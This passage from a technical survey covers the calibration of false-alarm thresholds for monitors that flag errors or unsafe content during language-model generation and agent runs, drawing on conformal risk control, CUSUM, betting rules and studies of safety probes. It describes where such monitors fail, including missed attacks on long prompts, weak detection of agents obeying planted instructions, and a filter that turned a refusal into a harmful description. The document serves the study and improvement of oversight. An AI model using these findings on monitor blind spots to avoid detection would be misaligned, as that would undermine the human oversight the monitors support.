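Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also works for losses that aren't yes-or-no but is looser here. With 100 texts, a 5% target and 95% confidence, it would allow no alarms.

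Much of the gap between the two guarantees comes from the small sample. With 1,000 correct texts, conformal risk control allows 49 false alarms and the exact bound allows 38. Each method also needs a minimum number of correct texts to set a threshold. For a 5% target, conformal risk control needs 19 and the exact bound needs 59. For a 1% target, they need 99 and 299. A team that recalibrates every week can reasonably rely on conformal risk control's average guarantee, since weeks above the target rate will be offset by weeks below it. If one threshold will be used for a year, the exact bound is a better choice.

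Both methods also require the loss to move in one direction as the threshold rises. False alarms meet this condition because raising the threshold can only remove them, but the net gain from corrections doesn't because it rises and then falls. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the true loss can exceed its target by almost any amount, so the guarantee can't be relied on when the loss is "accuracy lost to interventions".

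### How the calibrated thresholds performed

Schirmer and colleagues use safety scores, where a low score means danger, and raise an alarm when the score drops below a threshold. After conversion to error scores, the lowest safety score in a text becomes its highest error score. Their rule of choosing the largest valid safety threshold then becomes choosing the lowest valid error threshold, which detects as many errors as possible within the false-alarm limit.

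They tested the method on three datasets.

| Data | Source of the text | Detector | Scored after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Claude Haiku 4.5 (90% of answers correct) and Mistral-7B (26%) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model | Reasoning step |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | Conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | Reply |
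| FineHarm | Single exchanges, some of them harmful | A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this dataset | Token |

On MATH, another model, o3-mini, compared each final answer with the reference answer to check whether the solution was correct. If the generator made a mistake but later fixed it, the solution counts as correct, so flagging the mistake counts as a false alarm.

The researchers varied the false-alarm target and repeated the MATH runs ten times. Conformal risk control kept false alarms within the target on average, and the confidence bound kept them below it across the runs. Conformal risk control had higher power, the share of wrong generations that raise an alarm, because its threshold is less strict.

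The researchers also measured delay, the fraction of the text already written when a correct alarm goes off. On MATH, both methods raised their alarms about halfway through, earlier than e-valuator, a method that accumulates evidence over several steps. A system that regenerates from the flagged step would save about half the text on average, though errors that never raise an alarm don't count towards the delay.

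Power depended heavily on the detector. It was close to 1 on FineHarm, where the detector had trained on the same kind of data, but stayed below 0.8 on the red-teaming conversations. For Mistral's MATH solutions, the researchers also tried using the lowest log-probability the generator gave to any token in the step, which takes almost no extra compute. A log-probability of −3 corresponds to a probability of 0.05, or an error score of 0.95. The guarantee held for both this detector and the process reward model, but with the false-alarm target near 30%, the process reward model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions and the log-probabilities only about half.

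The same procedure can limit missed errors instead, by calibrating on the highest score in each *wrong* generation and choosing the highest threshold that still flags enough of those generations. Schirmer and colleagues found that this kept missed errors within the limit but raised more false alarms, particularly for Claude. They link this to Claude's larger share of correct answers, but that share doesn't by itself change the false-alarm rate among correct answers. A likelier explanation is that a strong model's few mistakes are subtle, so the threshold has to be very low to catch them. A single threshold generally can't meet tight limits on both missed errors and false alarms.

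### Filter tokens while leaving most good answers alone

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) limits false alarms over a whole generation in a system that intervenes on single tokens. A probe on the model's internal state estimates the "value" of each proposed token, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the token is kept. If the value is too low, the system discards the token and draws another. After 40 rejections, it uses the candidate with the highest value. The error score here is 1 minus the value.

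If the scores were the true probabilities, a formula would bound the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs. Let e be the share of all answers that end up unsafe, and t the threshold on the error score:

share of safe answers disturbed ≤ ((1 − t) / t) × (e / (1 − e))

Einbinder and colleagues prove this with martingales, the mathematics of fair games, but a counting argument gives the same result. Since the scores are true probabilities, an answer whose score reaches t for the first time has at least a probability t of ending up unsafe. So at least a share t of the answers that ever reach t will end up unsafe, which leaves at most (1 − t) / t safe answers for every unsafe one. The unsafe answers that reach t make up at most e of all answers, so the safe ones make up at most e × (1 − t) / t. Dividing this by 1 − e gives the largest share of safe answers that can ever reach t.

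If 16% of answers are unsafe, a threshold of 0.9 would trigger a correction in at most 2.1% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.79 in at most 5%. These limits don't depend on the length of the answer, because a true probability of eventual failure can only rarely reach 0.9 in answers that turn out to be safe.

A learned score can, because each new token is another chance for the estimate to be too high. Good average calibration at each position doesn't prevent this, since the threshold picks out the moments when the estimate happens to be highest. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold in practice by conformal risk control, using the lowest value in each safe answer. Their calibration set had 1,000 examples, about 86% of them safe on HH-RLHF, a dataset with many requests that invite harmful replies. The measured share of safe answers disturbed closely followed the target.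 On HH-RLHF, where 84% of answers were harmless without the filter, they report these results:

| Limit on safe answers disturbed | All answers left unchanged | Answers judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% |

At the 5% limit, the filter brought no visible benefit, and missed errors don't seem to be the main reason. The filter changed 17% of all answers. If it changed as many safe answers as the limit allows, those made up about 4 of the 17 percentage points, and unsafe answers made up the other 13. Since 16% of all answers were unsafe, the filter changed roughly four in five of them, yet the share of harmless answers didn't rise. BeaverTails, a similar dataset, shows the same pattern. The harmlessness figures have a standard error of almost three points, which could hide a small gain, but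 most of the changes to unsafe answers can't have made them harmless.

The reason may be that the filter uses the same threshold to discard a token and to accept its replacement. When the threshold on the error score is high, a replacement only has to be slightly less risky than the token it replaces, and the answer can continue towards the same ending. A stricter test for replacements might help, and it wouldn't disturb more safe answers, because the share disturbed depends only on when the filter first acts.

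Changing a safe answer can also make it harmful. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered model declined and suggested other topics. The filter changed one word of the refusal, and the model then described the device.

### The price in missed errors

A lower false-alarm rate per token means a higher threshold, which more errors fail to reach. Take a detector whose scores for correct tokens follow a bell curve, with the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations for wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.98. If the checks are independent and the generation-level false-alarm rate is held at 5%, its recall depends on the length of the text:

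| Tokens checked | False-alarm rate per token | Recall for a single wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 91% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 58% |
| 120 | 0.043% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 19% |

The loss is smaller when scores are correlated or when an error raises the scores of several tokens. Gao measured this loss for real detectors, using the exact bound at 95% confidence and a 5% target. Each detector combined a model's internal activity with features of the visible text. A case is "clean" if an alarm would be false.

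| What the detector predicts | Clean calibration cases | AUROC | False alarms on test | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.96 | 0.7% | 64% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 372 | 0.93 | 2.4% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction, over ten attempts | 100 | 0.80 | 0% | 3% |

Part of this loss in detection comes from having little data. With 69 clean cases, the exact bound allows no false alarms, so the first detector was far stricter than its 5% target required. More labelled texts would have allowed a lower threshold and more detections. In the third task, the problem was the detector itself. Another version reached an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction.

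Whether to limit the generation-level false-alarm rate depends on what a flag does. If a flag ends the generation or sends the whole answer to a person, one false alarm does as much harm as several, so this is the right rate to limit. If a flag only rewrites one step, the break-even rule already accounts for the damage each intervention may do, however long the text is, and an additional limit mostly adds missed errors. The limit also protects only fully correct texts, which can be rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps with 2% of them wrong, almost no text would be fully correct, so a threshold set to protect such texts would leave errors unrepaired with almost no benefit.

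### Longer outputs than those calibrated on

A longer text contains more checks, so its highest score tends to be higher. That score is not exchangeable with the scores of the shorter calibration texts, so the guarantee no longer holds. If the checks are independent, a threshold that gives a 5% chance of at least one false alarm over 120 tokens gives a 40% chance over 1,200.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, saw this happen with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The probes read inputs rather than generated text, and the thresholds were set to minimise a weighted error rate rather than by a conformal rule, but the maximum score over a longer text is still more likely to cross a fixed threshold.

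| How the probe combines its token scores | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 20 separate maximums | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Highest point of a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |

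Averaging over the whole prompt avoids the false alarms, but the harmless text around an attack dilutes its score, and the probe missed 88% of the long attacks. Taking the highest average over ten tokens worked well at both lengths. So a maximum doesn't always fail on long text, but results on short texts don't show whether a particular one will.

Differences in task matter as well as differences in length. For the planted instructions, Gao also set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate, and two of the detectors then flagged 14 and 15 of 75 clean test cases, or 19% and 20%. The test used different tasks from the calibration set. If the two sets had been alike, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The guarantee also applies only to the average over kinds of task. At the 5% setting, one detector that read only the visible text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7%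 overall but 14% on tasks in the messaging program Slack.

The simplest way to handle long texts is to calibrate on texts as long as the system will ever produce, and to recalibrate if the length limit rises. Checking less often also helps. Scoring the end of each step instead of every token might replace 120 checks with 12. A third option is to divide the false-alarm allowance by position. A system that writes up to 1,000 tokens could split them into five segments of 200 and calibrate a separate threshold on the highest score in each, with a 1% limit per segment. The chance of at least one false alarm then can't exceed 5%, however correlated the segments are, because it is never more than the sum of the segments' separate chances. Under conformal risk control, each segment needs at least 99 correct texts, and the later segments need enough texts that run that long.

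## Decide whether to act on one high score or wait for more evidence

All the thresholds so far trigger a correction after a single high score. But an error may instead produce several middling scores, each below a strict threshold, that together are good evidence of a mistake. Combining scores over several tokens or steps can catch such errors, though the model keeps building on the mistake while the scores accumulate.

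*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) reports that, in answers people had labeled for hallucinations (unsupported claims), 91% of hallucinated tokens were followed immediately by another, so the average hallucinated passage lasted about 11 tokens. A detector therefore has about 11 scores to combine, but if it waits for all of them, it reacts only as the passage ends.

### Require several flags in a row

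The simplest way to combine scores is to sound an alarm only when several tokens in a row score above a threshold. This threshold can be much lower than one that triggers an alarm on a single token, because correct tokens rarely exceed it several times in a row. Suppose 5% of correct tokens score above some threshold, independently of one another. An alarm that needs only one such token would go off in almost every correct text of 120 tokens, while one that needs three in a row would go off in only about 1.4% of them.

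Acting on a single score requires a much higher threshold to get the same 1.4%. The table compares the two rules for a detector whose scores on correct tokens follow a bell curve. The weak error raises scores just enough for half its tokens to pass the lower threshold, and the strong error raises them by five standard deviations.

| Error | Caught by one very high score | Caught by three flags in a row |
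|---|---|---|
| Weak, lasting 11 tokens | 21% | 55% |
| Strong, lasting one token | 91% | under 1% |

Neither rule is better in general. Three in a row suits faint errors that persist, and a strict single threshold suits a wrong digit.

The 55% also holds only if each token adds independent evidence. In Itkin's best detector, the scores of neighbouring correct tokens had a correlation of 0.94, and scores became mostly independent only when they were about 22 tokens apart. With correlation that high, a second and third flag add little to the first. Counting flags over whole steps, or over tokens spaced further apart, should help more.

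### Add up the evidence and reset it at zero

A single quiet token wipes out a run of flags. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is more forgiving. It dates from 1954 and is standard in quality control. After each token, the sum changes by the logarithm of a ratio:

new sum = max(0, old sum + log(how likely this score is in an error / how likely it is in correct text))

The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a chosen level, h. Suppose the detector flags 50% of the steps in an error and 10% of correct steps. A flagged step then adds log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, to the sum, and an unflagged step subtracts 0.59.

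The reset at zero matters when an error starts late. After ten steps without a flag, a plain running total would be −5.9, and the first three flags of a new error would not bring it back to zero. With the reset, the sum is still zero when the error starts, and two flags raise it to 3.2. The last step at which the sum was zero is also a natural estimate of where the error began, so a system can roll back to that point.

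The usual measure of false alarms for CUSUM is the mean run length, the average number of correct tokens before a false alarm. If the ratios are right, it is at least e^h, so an h of 4.6 gives at least 100 tokens. Raising this minimum a hundredfold, to 10,000 tokens, only requires doubling h, which in principle roughly doubles the delay before a real error triggers the alarm.

A trained detector gives scores rather than ratios. Itkin therefore subtracts a reference value from each token's log-odds of error and adds up the results. The reference value is halfway between the average log-odds of correct and hallucinated tokens, so correct tokens tend to lower the sum and hallucinated tokens tend to raise it.

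Itkin tested this on 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained a hallucination. The detectors used 33 measurements per token, including the generator's confidence in that token. Each threshold allowed one false alarm per 100 correct tokens.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the hallucination | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, single scores | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, single scores | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
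| Recurrent network, single scores | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

Most of the speedup came from better scores. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees cut the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the trees cut it by another 4.5 (95% interval 1.8 to 7.1). A CUSUM based on a crude bell-curve model of the measurements took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear classifier took without accumulation.

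The delays also make every detector look faster than it is, because they leave out the hallucinations it missed. If a missed hallucination counts as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average rises to between 56 and 66 tokens. CUSUM was the fastest of the four but caught the fewest hallucinations, so it may look fast partly because it missed those that take longer to detect.

The limit was also loose, because it matches the 1% rate per token that led to false alarms in about 70% of correct texts, as described in the previous section. The detectors still missed at least 60% of hallucinations.

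Calibrating the scores with temperature scaling can't shorten the delay, because it multiplies the sums and the alarm level by the same factor. Isotonic regression, another calibration method, increased the evidence gained per token by only 12%. Itkin estimates that the ideal detector for these measurements would need about 1.3 tokens, but no adjustment of the existing scores came close to that.

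### Bet on whether the run is failing

CUSUM controls how often false alarms occur, but not how many good runs ever have one. A betting rule controls that number. It treats each step as a small bet that the run is failing and uses the winnings to measure the evidence of failure.

1. Choose a tolerated flag rate for successful runs, here 0.1, and a rate to expect in failing runs, here 0.5.
2. Start the evidence at 1.
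3. At each flag, multiply the evidence by 0.5/0.1, which is 5.
4. At each quiet step, multiply it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.
5. Sound the alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the largest acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm.

With α at 0.05, the alarm level is 20. Two flags in a row take the evidence to 25 and trigger the alarm. A flag, a quiet step and another flag take it to 5, then 2.8, then about 14, which is too low to trigger it.

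If a successful run produces flags 10% of the time, the wager is fair, since 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 1. The evidence therefore stays at 1 on average. By Ville's inequality, such a quantity reaches 1/α with probability at most α, however long the run continues. For α = 0.05, this means at most 5% of successful runs reach 20, because if more did, those runs alone would push the average above 1.

The next table applies three rules to the same flags, with the CUSUM level set at log 20 to match.

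| Steps | Two flags in a row | CUSUM | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, flag | Alarm at step 2 | Alarm at step 2 | Alarm at step 2 |
| Flag, quiet, flag, quiet, flag | No alarm | Alarm at step 5 | Alarm at step 5 |
| Ten quiet steps, then only flags | Alarm at second flag | Alarm at second flag | Alarm at sixth flag |

The main difference is in the last row, where ten quiet steps shrink the betting evidence to 0.003 and a new error has to make up the loss. Betting is therefore better suited to deciding whether to abandon a run, and CUSUM to catching a mistake that starts late in a run that was going well. CUSUM is faster in that case, but its guarantee is weaker. At this level, it guarantees only an average of at least 20 correct steps before a false alarm, while betting guarantees that at most 5% of successful runs ever have one.

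That guarantee holds only if the chance of a flag in a successful run stays at or below 10%, whatever has happened so far. Clustered flags violate this condition. If a first flag has a 10% chance and raises the chance of a second to 50%, then 5% of successful runs raise a false alarm by step two, which uses up the whole allowance.

### Betting with learned evidence

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-picked flag rates with estimates from data. For each step, a small classifier estimates the chance of failure from all the scores so far. The evidence is the classifier's odds of failure divided by the base-rate odds. If 40% of runs fail (odds of 0.67) and the classifier gives an 80% chance of failure (odds of 4), the evidence is 4 / 0.67, or 6.

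If the estimated ratio is wrong, Ville's threshold no longer guarantees the false-alarm limit. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore record the highest evidence value in each held-out successful run and set the alarm level with an exact binomial bound, as in the previous section. Bad estimates then reduce the number of detections but don't break the false-alarm limit. With their settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs, in addition to the data used to train the classifiers.

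They compared the method with simpler ones on six datasets. These are the results on HotPotQA, with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, uncalibrated threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated evidence, variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated evidence, calibrated threshold (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Single score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

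The last two rows compare methods at different false-alarm rates, so some of the apparent advantage of accumulating evidence may come from that difference. The single-score method used less than a third of its false-alarm allowance, possibly because of tied scores. A language model that writes its scores as text tends to repeat round numbers, so lowering the threshold to the next score value can add many flags.

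With a 30% limit, e-valuator stopped failing runs on MATH after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues found the opposite on MATH, but they used a different reward model, and accumulating evidence helps less when each score is already informative.

The savings on MATH were also modest. By stopping runs early, e-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as much and left accuracy near 48%. In its best result, e-valuator kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens on one dataset.

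Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, also learn what should count as a flag. They started with 5,356 yes-or-no conditions on an agent's log, such as "at least 8 repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps", and searched for a combination that separates failing runs from successful ones. The winning monitor has seven rules and flags a step if any of them holds. Each step then multiplies the evidence by

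e^(λX) / (1 − r + r × e^λ)

where X is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, r is the tolerated flag rate and λ is the size of the stake. An r of 0.1 and a λ of log 9 give the factors 5 and 0.56 from the earlier example.

The learned flags were much weaker evidence. Successful runs often had flags on more than half their steps, so the tolerated flag rate was 0.78. A flag multiplied the evidence by only 1.07, and an unflagged step multiplied it by 0.77. With α at 0.01, the evidence had to reach 100, which took at least 73 flags.

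The researchers tried the monitor with a small coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. They learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on the other 120. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, saving 34% of the tokens. Skipping runs at random would have lost about a third of the successes for the same saving.

The false-positive rate was 13.6%, though, not 1%. Setting α to 0.01 limits only the false alarms that come from the betting, assuming successful runs stay within the tolerated flag rate. The learning step separately allowed about 10% of successful training runs to exceed its estimate of their usual rate. With only 22 successful test runs, the true false-positive rate could be about 3% to 35%.

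Accumulating evidence can go wrong. In one pair of runs, the monitor flagged every step, so the evidence rose identically and crossed 100 at step 73. One agent was repeating an edit that could never work, but the other had already changed the faulty setting by step 19 and went on to succeed. One of the rules behind the successful run's later flags requires at least two tool errors in the first 20 steps. Once true, that condition stays true, so the monitor counted the same old errors again at every step.

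An accumulating score also needs a way to fall. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, used a model of frustration to decide when to interrupt coding agents. In all five runs, the frustration score passed the threshold between actions 12 and 21 and stayed above it to the end. The three triggers fired on 39% to 83% of actions, depending on the run. A later erratum explains that the decay never ran and that none of the monitor's rules could record a recovery, correcting Modgil's initial interpretation that the agents never recovered. Because the score could only rise, no threshold could have made it useful for timing interruptions.

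### Score alarms against the moment the failure begins

AUROC for whole answers doesn't measure timing. A monitor can rank every failing answer above every successful one and still give its alarms at the end. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, propose an evaluation called PREWARN that does measure it:

1. Mark the token at which each failure begins.
2. On validation data, set the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within a chosen budget.
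3. Run the monitor on test data with that threshold fixed.
4. Compare the alarms with the start of each failure.

They applied it to language models that get stuck repeating themselves until they hit the length limit. The cases came from three models' answers to 3,630 prompts, with ten answers per prompt. A trivial rule that flags only the last token of an answer that reaches the limit had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model, but it can never give early warning because the loop has already used up all the remaining tokens.

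The researchers trained probes to raise an alarm before the loop begins. A frozen probe reads the model's own internal activity, while an adapted probe reads that of a lightly retrained copy, which requires a second pass. The table gives the median position of the first alarm, in tokens before or after the loop starts, for three false-alarm budgets.

| Probe | AUROC | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
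|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, frozen | 0.999 | 38 after | 172 before | 253 before |
| Apertus, adapted | 0.999 | 41 after | 214 before | 340 before |
| Llama, frozen | 0.999 | 250 after | 137 before | 368 before |
| Mistral, frozen | 0.992 | 300 after | 108 after | 57 after |

A stricter threshold delayed every alarm. On Apertus and Llama, cutting the budget from 5% to 1% made the alarms too late to serve as warnings, even though the probes still caught at least 97% of the loops.

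A system that only stops a loop loses almost nothing by acting 38 tokens late, because the typical Apertus loop ran for over 3,000 tokens. But steering the model away before the loop starts requires the looser threshold.

The two Apertus probes have nearly the same AUROC, but with a 5% budget, the adapted probe flagged 52% of the 256 tokens before the loop and the frozen probe flagged 19%. Much of this difference came from flags spread over the whole answer, so the share of first alarms that came before the loop was only slightly higher for the adapted probe, at 70% compared with 66%. Random alarms with the same budget came before the loop 25% of the time.

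De Negri and colleagues also tested requiring several flags in a row before an alarm, lowering the threshold each time to use the full 5% budget. For the adapted Apertus probe, requiring 64 flags instead of one raised the flagged share of those 256 tokens from 52% to 71%, but the median first alarm came later, at 177 tokens before the loop instead of 214. The lower threshold produced earlier flags, but waiting for 63 more tokens delayed the alarm by more than that gain. On Mistral, the frozen probe's flagged share rose from 3% to 41%, and its first alarm still came slightly later. More flags before a failure therefore don't imply an earlier first alarm, which is what matters for a system that acts on it.

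Good timing doesn't necessarily carry over to new tasks. On two kinds of prompt absent from training, the frozen Llama probe stayed within its false-alarm budget, but 20% of its first alarms came before the loop, down from 59%.

PREWARN also depends on people agreeing about where a failure begins. This is fairly easy for loops, where human reviewers kept the starting point chosen by a language model in 74% to 92% of cases. It is much harder when an agent goes astray slowly. Modgil asked three people to mark where they would intervene in a run of 56 actions. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, but all three never marked the same action. Their agreement was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.047, where 1 is perfect). Although this was a single run, the result is a reason to judge an agent's monitor by what happens after it intervenes rather than by whether it matches one person's timing.

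### Leave time for the agent to fix its own mistakes

Many errors don't need an intervention. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents fixed 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without help, often within a few steps. One agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, recognised the problem a step later and soon resumed its search. In 172 cases the agent recovered without visibly recognising the mistake.

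The recovery rate ranged from 33% for GPT-5 on web tasks to 66% for the best of three models on desktop tasks. The web records had no screenshots, so some recoveries may have been missed.

When an agent can fix its own errors, the break-even formula should use the probability of a lasting error. Intervening on an error the agent would fix anyway can't improve the result and may disrupt the recovery. If the agent fixes 52% of its errors, a step with an 80% chance of being wrong has only about a 39% chance of a lasting error. That is above the break-even of 0.14 for the free intervention in the earlier examples, but well below the 0.57 for the expensive one.

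Duan and colleagues trained a model to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. It beat the best existing method by 9% on macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure. A system could intervene at once on errors that look permanent and give the agent a few more steps to recover from the others.

Waiting gives errors time to spread. Itkin cites an experiment in which pushing a model into a hallucinating state corrupted the following text far more often than the reverse change repaired it. De Negri and colleagues define a repetitive loop as one from which the model never recovers, so waiting after one has begun only wastes tokens. An agent may also do something it can't undo, such as sending an email. A delay mostly wastes computation if the system can roll back to where the error began, but it does lasting harm if a reader has already seen the text or the next step has acted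 on it.

Consistent with the break-even formula, the calculation uses the same intervention values (R = 0.6, D = 0.1, c = 0.3) and counts an error that the agent would fix itself as a correct step. If the chance of a lasting error is 39%, intervening at once loses 0.13 of a repair on average.

Now suppose the system waits three steps and intervenes only if the problem is still visible. At that point the chance of a lasting error is 90%, but the delay has lowered the repair rate to 0.5. The system then intervenes in about 43% of cases and gains 0.14 in each, or 0.06 overall. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the repair rate stays above about 0.34.

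The answer changes when the intervention is harmless and subtracts only 0.05 from the gain. Acting at once then gains 0.18 and waiting gains 0.17, so even a small additional loss from delay favours acting on the first flag.

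## Spend a fixed number of corrections within one generation

A hard cap is another reason to wait, because a later step may be a better use of one of the few corrections even if the current step is probably wrong. But a correction still unused when the text ends is wasted. A single threshold can't account for both facts because it stays the same at every step, no matter how many corrections remain.

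### How a cap runs out

In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested caps of 8, 16, 32 and 64 interventions per answer. When a small reasoning model was unsure what to write next, a probe on its internal activity ranked the plausible tokens by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, and the system wrote the top one. It intervened only between tokens 4,000 and 8,000. The researchers then sampled 128 endings for each text. Without intervention, 50.2% of the endings were correct.

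| Cap | Probe's choice | Random plausible token | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| 16 | 52.3% | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| 32 | 53.9% | 51.3% | 52.1% |
| 64 | 54.5% | 51.8% | 50.6% |

The probe clearly beat no intervention only at a cap of 64, where it gained 4.3 points (interval 0.6 to 8.3). Even at that cap, its lead over random choice could be due to chance.

A weak probe is part of the reason. Its AUROC for ordering pairs of tokens was about 0.58, so eight choices could achieve little. But the system also chose where to intervene by the model's uncertainty alone, using roughly the most uncertain 5% of positions, or about 200 in 4,000 tokens. If it intervened at every such position, it would reach its cap of 8 after about 160 tokens. Many of those interventions would have helped little. At the uncertain positions the researchers studied, the best and worst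 plausible tokens differed in their chance of success by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by more than 14 points at only a tenth of positions.

A badly calibrated alarm also uses up the fixed number of corrections. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) monitored a compressed reasoning model with a cumulative sum like the one in the previous section. The sum grows when signs of uncertainty or word-for-word repetition exceed a baseline. When it reaches the alarm level, the system deletes the latest tokens, adjusts its sampling and resumes, up to a fixed number of times per answer.

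The first baseline was 0.15, but healthy text averaged 0.23. The sum therefore grew on almost every text, and the alarm went off in 93% to 95% of them. Raising the baseline to 0.41, the 90th percentile for healthy tokens, brought precision to 61%, against a base rate of 38%. The detector then caught 46% of the bad texts but flagged about 20% of the good ones, although its nominal false-alarm limit was 5%.

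Accuracy on 100 mathematics problems rose from 63% to 69% with corrections switched on. The system fixed ten answers and broke four (p = 0.18), using 28% more tokens. These figures appear to come from the first baseline, since Ettifouri and colleagues attribute the broken answers to indiscriminate intervention and tested the new baseline only on finished texts. They also acknowledge that the extra tokens alone might explain the gain.

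### BackPlay's limit on each round

Liu and colleagues' BackPlay limits how many corrections it makes as it generates, so that it doesn't use them all early. Its diffusion language model can fill several blank positions in one pass. It can also remask a filled position, which means turning it back into a blank and choosing again later, when more of the surrounding text exists.

Filling several positions at once saves time but causes errors, because the model chooses each token without seeing the others it is choosing in the same pass. Two words can each be reasonable and still not fit together. BackPlay's detector looks back for such mistakes:

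1. In each pass, the generator fills the blanks it is most confident about. The same pass gives error scores for the tokens already in place.
2. Every four passes, the system sets aside the positions it remasked most recently, up to four of them.
3. Among the remaining tokens, it picks the two with the highest error scores.
4. It remasks a picked token only if its score is above 0.75, so a round may use two corrections, one or none.

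Ranking directs the two corrections to the most suspicious tokens on the canvas, and the threshold prevents the system from correcting sound tokens merely because they rank highest. The gap of four passes lets new context build up between rounds. Excluding recently corrected positions stops one ambiguous token from being corrected repeatedly while the generator keeps writing the same word and the detector keeps rejecting it.

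Liu and colleagues used the same four settings for every task and for both their one-billion-parameter and eight-billion-parameter models. On the smaller model, correction raised GSM8K accuracy from 61.3% to 63.5%. The table gives the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K and the MBPP programming problems, with the average number of passes per answer in brackets.

| Tokens per pass | GSM8K, no correction | GSM8K, BackPlay | GSM8K, random remasking | MBPP, no correction | MBPP, BackPlay |
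|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% (160) | 76.7% (246) | 75.8% (338) | 39.8% (119) | 40.2% (134) |
| 2 | 70.3% (78) | 74.3% (109) | 72.0% (156) | 35.6% (59) | 40.0% (70) |
| 3 | 61.3% (52) | 70.8% (66) | 66.6% (75) | 30.4% (44) | 35.8% (46) |
| 4 | 56.2% (40) | 67.5% (50) | 63.1% (59) | 24.6% (30) | 33.8% (36) |
| 5 | 47.7% (37) | 59.5% (40) | 51.1% (41) | – | – |

Correction helps most when the generator produces several tokens per pass. On GSM8K, it gains 11.3 points for 27% more passes at four tokens per pass, but only 1.3 points for 54% more passes at one token per pass. On MBPP, BackPlay at two tokens per pass matches plain decoding at one token per pass with 42% fewer passes.

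A system can also use extra passes to decode more slowly, so the fairest comparison is between methods using the same number of passes. With 50 passes on GSM8K, BackPlay scores 67.5%, while plain decoding would score about 60.5%, estimated by linear interpolation between neighbouring results.

Random remasking, which gives tokens random scores, does badly on this comparison. It beats plain decoding in every row of the table, but it scores 72.0% with 156 passes, while plain decoding scores 75.4% with 160. With 59 passes, random remasking scores 63.1%, and plain decoding would score about 63.5%. Up to about 160 passes, anyone without a useful detector would do at least as well by filling fewer tokens per pass.

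However, the random control doesn't make the same number of corrections as BackPlay. Its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so with 20 tokens available, there is a 98% chance that at least two exceed 0.75. The control therefore uses its full allowance in nearly every round, whereas the learned detector can make no corrections in a round. Part of the difference in passes reflects how many corrections each system made, rather than how well it chose which tokens to correct. A matched control would remask randomly chosen tokens, but only as many in each round as the detector did.

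In another control, Liu and colleagues trained a detector on words drawn at random from the vocabulary instead of on the generator's own mistakes, and kept the threshold at 0.75. At three tokens per pass on GSM8K, the system left most of its correction allowance unused, taking 53 passes compared with 52 without correction, and scored 63.6% instead of 70.8%. Real mistakes were probably too plausible for this detector to score them above 0.75. Even with the same cap, a threshold that suits one detector can result in almost no corrections with another.

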